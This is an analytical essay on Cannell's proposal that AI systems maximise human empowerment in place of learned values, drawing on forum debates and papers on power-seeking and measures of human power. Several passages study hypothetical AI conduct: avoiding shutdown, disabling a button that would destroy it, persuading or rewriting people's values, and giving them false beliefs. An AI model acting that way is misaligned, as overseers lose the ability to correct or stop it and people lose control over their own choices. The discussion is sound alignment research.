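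That reply leaves little disagreement about how the drives arose, but it concedes much of what the commenter needed. A drive can make us seek something other than the benefit that explains why we have it. People presumably like sweetness because it once led their ancestors to sugar, but many are happy with a sweetener that has no calories. Salge and colleagues give a similar example of an animal that moves away from a fire because the fire hurts, without considering its chances of survival. If a person in severe pain could choose either relief or a wider range of options, the evolutionary history of pain wouldn't show that she should prefer the options.

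The infant experiments suggest that control can be enjoyable very early in life. This fits Cannell's view but doesn't establish it, because people could enjoy control and also enjoy comfort and company for other reasons. Cannell accepts that some choices trade influence for pleasure, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone. He counts spending money on friends as exchanging financial empowerment for social empowerment. This may often be right, but if any enjoyable evening can count as a gain in social empowerment, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

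A stronger test would make people give up something they want in order to keep their options open. Researchers could offer participants a choice between a pleasant activity and extra options in a later game, and vary whether those options would ever be useful. Participants who kept choosing useless options would seem to value empowerment for its own sake, while those who gave up the activity only for useful options would be treating empowerment as a means. The stakes would still be small, and the participants would have agreed to play. A model can predict very well which items a player will combine in a game and still give us little reason to think that she would skip dinner with her friends to keep her options open by saving money.

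## The argument for using empowerment in place of human values

Cannell's proposal requires only that empowerment be useful for whatever people want in the long run, even if they don't want it for its own sake. If it is useful in this way, an AI could help a person without learning her goals, much as a caretaker can help a visitor by lending her a master key without asking where she is going. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) had already suggested empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. Cannell went further and argued that it could replace most of the work of teaching an AI what people value.

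### The four claims

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* lists four claims and asserts that at least one of them must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to an AI with general, human-level abilities.
3. Such an AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

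Cannell rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. He finds instrumental convergence intuitively obvious and well supported. He thinks it would be good news for a different reason if convergence were false, presumably because an AI with an arbitrary goal would then have no general reason to seek power. If convergence holds, some approximation of empowerment will probably be useful to a planner. A powerful planner will also need a world model that includes itself and the people around it.

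In Cannell's design, the selfish AI and the altruistic AI both predict how the world might unfold and look for a particular agent in each predicted future. They estimate that agent's empowerment and choose actions that lead to high estimates. The selfish AI looks for itself and the altruistic AI looks for the people it serves, but they can use the same world model, planner and method of estimating empowerment. Cannell compares the altruistic version to the golden rule, because it treats a person as it would want to be treated in her place if it cared about the distant future.

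One commenter asked why all four claims couldn't be false, and the logic does have a gap there. An advanced AI could find empowerment useful and model people accurately while pursuing another goal, such as a company's profits. The fourth claim follows only if somebody's empowerment is the AI's final objective. Also, only the altruistic design needs a detailed model of what a person could work out, so the two designs differ in more than whose empowerment they pursue.

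Cannell relies on a separate claim about patience to argue that a person is better off when an AI raises her empowerment. None of the four claims implies this.

### The convergence claim

Suppose that a person has some unknown value function $V$, which scores the state of the world $w_t$ at each time $t$. Let $P$ score the same state by how much power it gives her, and let $f$ be a planner that takes a way of scoring futures and returns a plan. With β as the discount factor, Cannell's claim is

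$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

In words, as β approaches 1, planning for a person's empowerment yields the same plans as planning for her unknown utility.

The idea is that patient people lose little by gathering means before they pursue their ends. Suppose that fetching a master key takes the visitor three extra steps. At β = 0.5, the delay reduces the value of whatever she does next by 87.5%, so she will fetch the key only if it helps a great deal. At β = 0.99, the reduction is only 3%, and she will probably fetch the key whether she wants to reach the archive or the canteen.

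Cannell says the claim holds for a wide class of value functions, and for discount factors that seem to include or overlap the human range. He bases it on mathematical theorems about power-seeking, which he mentions but doesn't work through. According to a reply to *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023), in the extreme case where the discount factor is exactly 1, all agents are in some sense indistinguishable, because the best plan for each of them is to take control of the universe.

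Cannell also gives a version for a planner that samples whole futures instead of picking the best one. It weights each future by its probability times its value, and he expects the results to be the same whether the value comes from $P$ or from $V$. This requires more than agreement about which future is best. Suppose two futures are equally likely, a person values them at 3 and 1, and they would give her 2 bits and 1 bit of empowerment. Both scores rank the same future first, but the planner would draw it 75% of the time using her values and 67% of the time using her empowerment.

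Cannell also uses the convergence claim to answer the standard worry that a proxy tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. He replies that empowerment is, by construction, the proxy on which the plans of nearly all reasonable utility functions converge. This reply depends on the convergence claim being true, so it can't add support for that claim.

### What "bound" could mean

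In the comments on his post, Cannell calls empowerment a "good bound" on the long-term part of utility. "Bound" could mean several things, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not support it in the others.

It could mean that the two objectives lead to the same plans, as in his formula. Their scores could then be very different, as long as an AI always acted the same whichever objective it used.

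"Bound" could also have its mathematical meaning, with a person's empowerment setting a ceiling or a floor on her utility. Simple cases count against both. A visitor who can never leave the one room she loves has no empowerment over where she goes, but she may have everything she wants. If she can reach 13 rooms, she has 3.70 bits of empowerment, but her utility is low if all of them are on fire. A weaker guarantee does hold, which is that a person who chooses well can't end up worse off if an AI adds options without removing or spoiling any. But a higher empowerment score doesn't show that she kept her old options. Thirteen new rooms score higher than six familiar ones, even if the canteen was among the six and isn't among the thirteen.

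Finally, empowerment could be the best objective when nobody knows what a person will value. Cannell argues that human values are complex and drift over time, so errors in modelling them compound. An AI that handled this uncertainty properly would spread its belief as widely as possible over the values people might come to have. He claims that maximising empowerment is then equivalent to maximising the average over those possible values, at least for a wide class of them.

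This is the most plausible of the three meanings, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each room will turn out to be worth between 0 and 1 to the visitor, with every value equally likely and each room independent of the others. If she will be able to pick the best of $n$ rooms, it will be worth $n/(n+1)$ to her on average. That is 0.86 for 6 rooms and 0.93 for 13, so an AI that knows nothing about her tastes should give her the 13. But suppose it learns that one of the 6 rooms is the canteen, and that she will value the canteen at 0.95. The best of those 6 rooms will now be worth 0.96 to her on average, so the AI should give her those instead, even though there are fewer of them.

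Even when the AI knows nothing about her values, the two objectives can favour different choices once chance is involved. Suppose the AI can give her 4 rooms for certain, or toss a coin that gives her either 1 room or 25. The certain option gives her 2 bits of empowerment and the coin toss gives her 2.32 bits on average, so an AI that maximises her average empowerment will toss the coin. But her average value is 0.80 with the certain option and 0.73 with the coin toss.

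Cannell needs the strongest of these meanings when he uses convergence to rule out terrible futures. If empowerment and a person's values lead to the same plans, an AI that pursues her empowerment can't do anything she would object to in the long run. But if empowerment is only the best choice of goal under uncertainty, pursuing it can still turn out badly, and an AI that learns something about her should change its goal.

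### The short term and the problem of hoarding

Cannell means empowerment to stand in for only the long-term part of utility, beyond some reasonable cutoff. An AI working purely for a person's empowerment would always prefer $100 in savings to a $100 meal, and he explains that the "(almost)" in his title refers to cases like this. Values that the AI has learned from people would supply the short-term part, which he expects to be much easier to learn. That seems right for meals, since a person can report the next day whether she enjoyed her dinner, but no one can give that kind of feedback on the next century.

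How much this leaves for learned values depends on how patient people are. If a person receives the same amount of value every year forever and multiplies it by 0.95 for each year of delay, the first ten years account for 40% of the total. With a factor of 0.99, they account for about 10%.

Two commenters, one of them Charlie Steiner, objected that an AI trying to empower them would want them to accumulate resources without ever spending any. Cannell agreed that thinking long-term favours saving over spending.

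A person can take 1 unit of something she enjoys every year for ever, starting now. Or she can wait a year and take 10% more every year from then on, and each further year of waiting adds another 10%. Taking it now is worth $1/(1-\beta)$, and stopping after $k$ waits is worth

$$\frac{(1.1\beta)^k}{1-\beta}$$

Each wait multiplies the value by 1.1β, so waiting wins when β is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

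| Years waited | Value at β = 0.90 | Value at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 31.1 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 180.7 |
| For ever | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, a person can always do better by waiting one more year before she stops, but she gets nothing if she never stops. No plan therefore maximizes her utility. Suppose an AI scores her each year by the size of the offer open to her, as a rough measure of her empowerment. The plan that scores highest is to wait forever, which is the worst plan for her.

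Cannell suggests that designers could tune the AI's discount factor to match the human one, although he warns that too much tuning would break the convergence he relies on. Tuning wouldn't help in this example, because the offer is larger in every later year if she waits, so waiting scores higher at any β. The AI would have a reason to value her taking the offer only if it took her own values into account.

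Real opportunities don't grow by 10% forever, and people die. Cannell argues that death limits how patient a person can sensibly be, and he expects people to become more patient if technology lets them live indefinitely. Suppose our saver is perfectly patient, with β = 1, but has only 50 years left. She does best by waiting 39 or 40 years (the totals are the same) and then taking the offer until she dies. With 500 years left, she would wait 489 or 490. An AI that scores only the size of her offer would have her keep waiting, which matches her own plan for about 98% of that time, but everything she enjoys happens in the remaining 2%. A longer life means the two plans match for a larger share of the time, but it doesn't make the difference between them less important.

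The example exaggerates by assuming that she enjoys the hundredth unit as much as the first. Most people would want to take something along the way. But how much they would take, and when, again depends on what they enjoy.

Stephen Zhao doubts that anyone can find a good cutoff between the short term and the long term. He considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it partly because of problems like this. An AI with too early a cutoff would take a short-sighted view of empowerment, while one with too late a cutoff would never let people spend their money. A fixed number of years would create odd cases near the boundary, and he doesn't think a cutoff that adjusts itself would be easy to design. A mixed objective also has to weigh present enjoyment against bits of future influence, and neither the formula for empowerment nor the convergence claim provides a way to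 do that.

### Would it erase what people care about?

Steiner's main objection is that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would prefer to change his values, by persuading or rewriting him, until he wanted power as an end in itself. It would oppose his using his power, he argues, because using power depletes it. He would then end up the same as a sadist, or as a machine that wants only paperclips. He compares a person's changing values to water running downhill. Water that runs into a nearby pond stays close to its source, but too many rivers lead to the ocean, where the water keeps no trace of where it started.

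Cannell replied that the future branches outwards, so two people who both seek power will still follow different paths from different starting points. He also argued that an AI maximising someone's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change her long-term goals, though it may have one to make her more patient. He added that an AI cleverer than people would do better to create wealth for her than to make her better at creating it. Steiner answered that he had meant the AI would erase the effect of his goals on the world, whether or not it changed the goals. Cannell responded that this could not happen, because an AI seeking to empower someone would also give that person power over the AI.

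The standard formula for empowerment takes the maximum over everything a person could do, so her empowerment at a given moment doesn't depend on what she wants. An AI that maximizes her empowerment therefore gains nothing at that moment by changing her goals. But an AI that plans over years also has to predict what she will do. If it expects her to spend her savings on her friends, it expects her to have less empowerment afterwards, so it has a reason to stop her, either by changing her mind or by restricting her access to the money.

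The commenter who had questioned Cannell's account of human drives raised a similar case. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which would be good. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. The commenter couldn't see how the formula would treat these differently. Cannell replied that the AI would be better at gathering the resources itself, which explains why it might prefer the first plan but gives it no reason to avoid doing both.

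Cannell accepts some of this in his original post. He says the AI could make an easy gain by using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment. He expects that later, when human minds become the limiting factor, the AI will aim to change some aspects of them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because of convergence. He also allows that pursuing only empowerment might eventually strip away some human values, though clearly not most of them.

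Cannell defends this partly by arguing that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to drift anyway. The same commenter replied that those values determine what kind of future we get, and that people care whether their values develop or simply disappear. Cannell answered that future minds competing for resources would face pressure towards empowerment in any case, and that they would still form a varied society. This prediction may be good, but it is a weak reason to use empowerment in place of human values. If competition already pushes people towards power at the expense of other things they value, that could be a reason to want an AI that counteracts that pressure.

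Steiner also compares empowerment with Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity. An AI that maximised compression progress wouldn't produce music, even though music is compressible, because other things would score higher. Similarly, we single out social status and intelligence as empowering because we want them for other reasons and then notice that they also bring power. An AI searching for whatever brings the most power might find something quite different.

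Cannell's remaining safeguard is that the AI would have to preserve a person's identity. He argues that this follows because the AI has to find the same person in each predicted future to compute her empowerment over time. Steiner objects that the AI would treat this as a constraint to work around, since the future being would only have to pass the AI's test for being her and could otherwise be very different. Cannell concedes that identifying the right agents seems to be much of the challenge.

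*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* responds to the same worry by proposing that an AI should maximise the diversity of states over the universe's whole history, including the diversity of ecosystems. This would leave people some freedom to make choices that don't empower them, such as moving to the mountains. But diversity on that scale is at least as hard to define as empowerment, and it gives the AI no particular reason to favour what people want.

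### Giving up options

People sometimes want fewer options. Zhao's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have someone tie them to a tree in protest. At some point, he argues, we want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. He also cites an experiment in which an assistant that gave empowerment too much weight kept a simulated lunar lander hovering instead of letting its pilot land.

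Cannell counts the submarine trip, like money spent on friends, as an exchange of one kind of empowerment for another, since the tourists gain knowledge and a good story. Many commitments work like this. A borrower who signs a binding contract gives up the option of keeping the money, and gets a loan that nobody would have given her otherwise. The protester is a harder case, because her protest works only if she can't easily leave, and her gain is that the tree stays standing. Someone could count this as influence over the forest, but then the AI would need to know that she cares more about the forest than about being able to leave.

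JenniferRM, another commenter, asked about a person who spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides that she wants to die. Cannell replied that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up, but that it might by then have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. Cannell added that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some such deaths, since they would barely lower humanity's total empowerment. In that case, whether the AI lets her decide would depend on how little she adds to that total, not on her reasons for wanting to die.

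Cannell also argues that preventing suicide is a point in favour of empowerment, because an ideally aligned AI would prevent it too. His standard for ideal alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In his example, a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumour that makes a happy man called Bob suicidal. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and he would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell adds that people become more patient as they get better at foreseeing the future, and that most people want others to live.

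The argument is convincing for Bob, whose wish to die comes from a curable illness. It doesn't cover a dying patient whose suffering nobody can yet relieve, or JenniferRM's example, in which nothing suggests an illness. Zhao pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and said he thinks it is sometimes the right choice.

These cases matter to the theory even if they are rare. Cannell admits that the convergence clearly fails for suicidal agents, and his division between short-term and long-term utility can't solve this problem. A person who would rather not be alive in any future year disagrees with the AI about the long term, and greater patience increases the disagreement. A milder version of the problem applies to anyone who permanently wants less power than she could have, perhaps because she wants others to have it instead or fears what it would do to her.

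### Consent

An AI that can misjudge what people want could ask them. One commenter argued that taking empowerment seriously leads to an ethics of consent, in which an AI should never act on people without their permission. The AI would notice when people were trying to empower themselves and offer to help, like the paperclip assistant in old office software.

Cannell remarked that a powerful enough person could ignore the AI's wishes. A commenter objected that the design has failed if she has to overpower or bargain with the AI to get something she might validly want. In that case, the commenter argued, she would again need the AI to be corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Cannell's post had set corrigibility aside on the grounds that it is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right objective. He replied that she wouldn't have to negotiate with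 an AI that was maximising her empowerment, because it would want to give her more options. He considers it plausible that the AI would eventually hand all its computing power to people and decide that it had no further reason to exist.

Whether an AI that maximises empowerment would respect a refusal depends on how it scores one. Suppose the visitor is in a corner of the open grid, with 6 rooms within two steps, and the AI offers to move her to the middle, where there are 13. If she says yes, the AI has lost almost nothing by asking. If she says no, her empowerment stays at 2.58 bits, and the AI could raise it to 3.70 by moving her anyway. Ignoring her answer would also take away her influence over the AI, which a measure with a long enough horizon would count as a loss, but the AI would then weigh that loss against the extra rooms. A rule of consent settles the matter without any such calculation,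 so it has to be added to the objective and can't be derived from it. Adding it seems worthwhile, but the AI would have an incentive to talk people into agreeing, so it would also have to leave them free to say no.

### Unfamiliar futures

The commenter who had asked about Monday and Tuesday also doubted that empowerment is a clear enough idea to give to a very capable AI. We understand it well enough from ordinary examples of people helping people, but most of us wouldn't know how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An AI that learned the concept from everyday examples might have no reliable way to extend it to a future very different from the present. The commenter proposed that researchers work out the right formula now, give it its own name and train the AI on many worked examples.

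Cannell replied that he wasn't relying on a learned concept. In his design, engineers build the empowerment measure into the AI as its core objective. He agreed that finding the right formula was a research task. Even if researchers find one, they still have to get an AI to adopt it.

A precise formula removes the vagueness but can give answers that nobody should accept. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control for the universe whose buttons nobody has explained, and a commenter on Cannell's post describes a similar device that scrambles a person's actions and then uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Cannell proposed handling secret cryptocurrency keys by counting only what an agent could realistically plan, which would presumably help here too. But he has yet to write down this measure, and convergence results for simpler measures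 may not carry over to it.

Another commenter asked what the measure gives for an agent without a clear utility function, who might want contrary things at different times. Cannell answered that empowerment doesn't use a utility function, so an AI could calculate it for anything that has outputs. This is a practical advantage, because people's preferences are often inconsistent. But his formula compares planning for $P$ with planning for $V$. If a person has no consistent $V$, the right-hand side is undefined, and the claim that the two plans converge has no clear meaning for that person.

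### Whom to empower

Empowerment can be measured for anything with outputs, so someone has to decide whose outputs count. A printer that can put any pattern of dots on a page has a much larger channel to the world, in bits, than a person choosing between two doors. Cannell asks whether the AI would serve all of humanity, or also animals, aliens, the dead and fictional characters. He answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agents, and thinks a broader definition of agents would probably hold up better over time.

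In his own account, an AI that used a narrow definition and empowered only a particular set of people might try to end human reproduction, since children would use resources without adding to those people's empowerment. He expects this tendency to weaken as the definition broadens. He also grants that simply maximising the empowerment of a single brain could be a tragic failure, because people are partly altruistic.

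He considers several ways to include other people. The AI could treat humanity as a single coordinated agent and calculate its empowerment, though he isn't sure this would work. It could also treat a person as spread across several brains, since each of us carries rough models of the people we know. The reply to *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* suggests weighting every possible agent in the world by the strength of the evidence that it is an agent, and compares this to the way children sometimes feel sorry for inanimate objects.

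None of these gives a rule for cases where empowering one person disempowers another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes one, an aggregate that counts inequality against a plan, but how strongly to count it is a value judgement that can't be derived from any measure of options. Whether the turtle counts is also such a judgement. An AI could in principle let each person decide what to do with her influence, but its designers would first have to decide who receives it and how far one person's gain can justify another's loss.

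## What has been proved about empowerment and people's goals

The best-known theorems about instrumental convergence come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it in reward instead of bits. Suppose nobody knows which reward function $R$ an agent has, but each candidate has some probability. For each candidate, work out the most discounted reward the agent could collect from its current state $s$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. The average over the candidates, after a small adjustment, is what they call POWER:

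$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The adjustment subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does, and rescales the rest to an average per step. Suppose again that each room is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the visitor. Her POWER is $n/(n+1)$ if she can go to any of $n$ rooms and stay there, as in the last section's calculation, and 0.5 if she is in a cell she can never leave. So an AI that maximised a person's POWER would do the best it could for her without knowing her goals, provided that its candidate goals were right and that she would act perfectly.

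For a patient agent, two rooms joined by a two-way door have nearly the same POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The corner of the open grid therefore has nearly as much POWER as the middle. The large losses come from steps the agent can't reverse, such as entering the cell.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose a visitor can go left into a single room or right into a hall that leads to two rooms, and every room locks behind her. She is patient, so only the room she ends up in matters. If the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders.

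The same count works for any three different values. Whenever the left room is best, swapping its value with that of a room on the right makes the right side best. In general, the argument requires the right side to contain a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, but with different states. "Most" then means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its values among the states favour going right as favour going left.

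This symmetry is common when someone can shut the agent down. Being off is usually a single state that never changes, while staying on leaves many possible end states, so most reward functions favour staying on. The effect depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. An agent that considers only the reward at its next step is equally likely to prefer left or right if the rewards there come from the same distribution.

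### From most goals to one person's goals

The theorems rely on counting reward functions, but a particular person has only one set of goals. If she wants the room on the left, an AI that sends her right is wrong every time. The count also gives equal weight to every shuffle, including those in which she values being on fire as much as she now values a good meal. Few people have goals like that, so a result that holds for most shuffles may not hold for most people. POWER also depends on the candidate goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only candidate goal is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER.

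The theorems also don't imply that a person's whole plan will match a plan for maximising her POWER, which Cannell's convergence claim requires. An AI that maximised only her POWER would have her wait in the hall, where both rooms are still open. Hardly any goals give her a reason to stay there, though many give her a reason to pass through.

Even at the first step, the action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for two-thirds. Similarly, suppose the visitor can take a short passage to two rooms, or a longer one to the same two rooms and a third. The longer passage gives her more options, but it is worth the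 extra steps only if she wants the third room.

Finally, the theorems describe agents that act perfectly on their own behalf, whereas a person with an AI assistant makes mistakes and may not know her options. The theorems are a good reason to give someone more options when her goals are unknown, but not to keep adding options when she would rather do something else.

### Measuring what a person can attain

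Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure that allows for people's mistakes. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the visitor is in the canteen. Attainment is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced by a discount for delay. The AI can calculate it by working backwards:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

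Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor. If the canteen is two doors away, each door works 90% of the time, a failure ends the attempt, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, then her attainment is 0.79.

The average over next states uses the AI's model of how the person would act if she had that goal. The model includes her false beliefs, so it handles the visitor who trusts the swapped labels on a panel. She has 1 bit of empowerment, but her attainment is 0 for both rooms.

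The AI doesn't guess which goal she has. It calculates her attainment for every goal on a list and combines the results into her individual power:

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

If she can reach any of $k$ goals for certain, her individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as her empowerment. Raising the exponent ζ reduces the weight of outcomes she can't reach reliably. Suppose she can choose between two certain outcomes in one case, and between two coin tosses that together cover four outcomes in another. At ζ = 1, both sums are 2. At ζ = 2, the certain outcomes still give 2 but the coin tosses give only 1, so her individual power is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second.

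Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions, for example that adding a goal she can't reach should change nothing. They consider ζ = 2 a natural choice. Their conditions for attainment allow more than one formula for it, and they say they picked the simplest.

The measure can favour fewer options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, because she is in a hurry or the menu is confusing. With ζ = 2, her individual power is highest when she has 19 options:

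| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 | 6.64 |

The AI also has a reason to label its buttons correctly and commit to what they do, because the human can then plan better. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, she gives the wrong command one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99. The AI does best to ask for confirmation once, which raises her attainment from 0.89 to 0.96. If it asked twice, the added delay and chances of error would outweigh the benefit.

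The formula also has less welcome consequences. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases the AI would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help to her. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lower their attainment. A person may have good reasons to destroy an AI or to want the truth about her neighbours, but these count in the formula only as far as they affect her chances of reaching the goals on the list.

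### Adding up people, moments and risks

An AI that serves several people has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $h$ runs over the people and a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. At ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by her effective number of attainable goals, and the AI tries to make the total small. If one person has 1 bit and another has 3, the total is ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. If both have 2 bits, it is 0.5, so the AI prefers equality.

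The formula also discourages the AI from taking away a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that each contributes 1/2 to a total of 1. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option, she alone contributes 1, and no gain for the other can make up for that. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives this as a reason to set ξ to 1.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the total starts at 1.5, so the AI could take one person's last choice if doing so made the other two powerful enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains by $k$ others cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice when $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. For this to hold with eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the power of the least powerful people.

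They treat time and chance in the same way. The long-term score is

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

where $P_u$ is the combined power at time $u$ and $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor. A larger η counts periods of low power more heavily, and a larger ρ does the same for unlucky outcomes. This reverses the last section's result for the choice between 4 rooms for certain and a coin toss for 1 room or 25, where average empowerment favoured the toss. With all these parameters set to 1 and only one moment to consider, the certain option scores 2 bits and the toss scores 0.94.

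The conditions that Heitzig and Potham list also permit formulas that ignore risk or seek it. They choose cautious formulas because their main worry is disempowerment. So the caution is a value judgement that they put into the formula, and they then derive its consequences mathematically.

They also have the AI choose each action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term score it expects after that action. If one of two actions scores 1 bit higher, the AI takes it 97% of the time at β = 5 and 67% of the time at β = 1. They prefer this method, which they call soft maximisation, to always taking the highest-scoring action because the world model will contain errors and the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, so an action may score highest because of a mistake.

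Soft maximisation helps most when the AI's mistakes are small. If the AI overrates a harmful action by 10 bits, then even at β = 1 it is about 1,000 times as likely to take that action as an equally good one it scores correctly. Soft maximisation also makes the AI sometimes take an action it correctly thinks is worse, which could be harmful if the action is irreversible.

### Four buttons and a chain of inequalities

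Heitzig's later paper with Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connects attainment to empowerment through goal revelation. This is how much an observer learns from the course of events about which goal a person was pursuing. If the observer initially considers $N$ possible goals equally likely, goal revelation is at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

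Suppose a panel has four buttons, each labeled with the name of a different room, and a visitor presses the button for the room she wants to reach. The table compares four versions of the panel. The last two have another 1,024 buttons, each of which puts a different pattern on a wall display that nobody cares about.

| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Attainment of each goal |
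|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Every label wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct labels, plus 1,024 patterns | 10.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Patterns work, room buttons don't | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |

Even if every label is wrong, each button still opens a different door, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out what she wanted. If the button labelled "archive" always opens the canteen, an open canteen door means she wanted the archive. Goal revelation therefore stays at 2 bits, although she never gets where she wants to go. The extra patterns raise only her empowerment, as long as she can still find the right button among them.

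The general result is a chain of three inequalities:

$$B\;\le\;\text{goal revelation}\;\le\;\text{directed information}\;\le\;\text{empowerment}$$

$B$ is a lower bound that the AI can calculate from individual power. Directed information here measures how much the person's actual actions influence what follows. Empowerment is the closed-loop version, calculated over the whole sequence of events.

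The floor comes from an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. If every attainment is 0.9, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the observer can still be when the guess has an error rate of $e$:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty}\le H_2(e)+e\log_2(N-1)$$

The first term covers doubt about whether the guess is right, and the second covers doubt about which other goal it was if the guess is wrong. For four goals and $e$ = 0.1, the limit is 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits, so events must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. To get $B$ in general, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an error rate of $1-2^{I}/N$, and set $B$ to zero if the guess might be no better than chance. At ζ = 1, this gives the same 1.37 bits. At ζ = 2, individual power is lower and the floor falls to about 1 bit. The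 argument requires that no two goals on the list can both come true.

The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through her actions, so events can't carry more information about her goal than her actions put into them. The proof uses directed information because she also reacts to events as they happen, and the usual inequality for a one-way chain from goals to actions to events can fail with such feedback. Any gap between the two quantities is influence that her goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of pressing buttons at random.

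The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way she could behave, including the way she actually behaves.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. A person who never touches the panel has 2 bits of empowerment but exerts no influence. If she presses the four buttons at random, she exerts 2 bits of influence but reveals nothing about her goal. If every button is mislabelled, she reveals her goal completely but attains nothing. High empowerment, influence or revelation therefore doesn't guarantee that she can get what she wants, though high attainment guarantees some of each.

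An AI that maximises a person's empowerment can leave her unable to reach any of her goals, even when it could have made every one reachable. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has four goals and three steps, and the AI can enable either the doors to those goals or a board of seven switches that she doesn't care about. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the doors give her 3.70, so the AI enables the switches. Her attainment is then 0 for every goal, when it could have been 1. Adding switches or steps widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

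These results concern possible worlds and depend on what the person knows. Someone who can try the mislabelled panel several times will probably learn which button opens which door, and her attainment will recover, but she can't do that if the first press is irreversible.

Anthropic's AI model Claude did the derivations and drafted the paper under one researcher's direction. The researchers then used additional AI models to check the mathematics. The proofs use standard inequalities, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

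### The encrypting box

In 2022 a commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* used the scrambling device from the last section to raise much the same problem. The device encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. An AI that maximised her empowerment might force her to use it, because her empowerment is enormous when each action leads to a different future. But she can't work out which action leads to which future, so she has almost no chance of getting one she likes.

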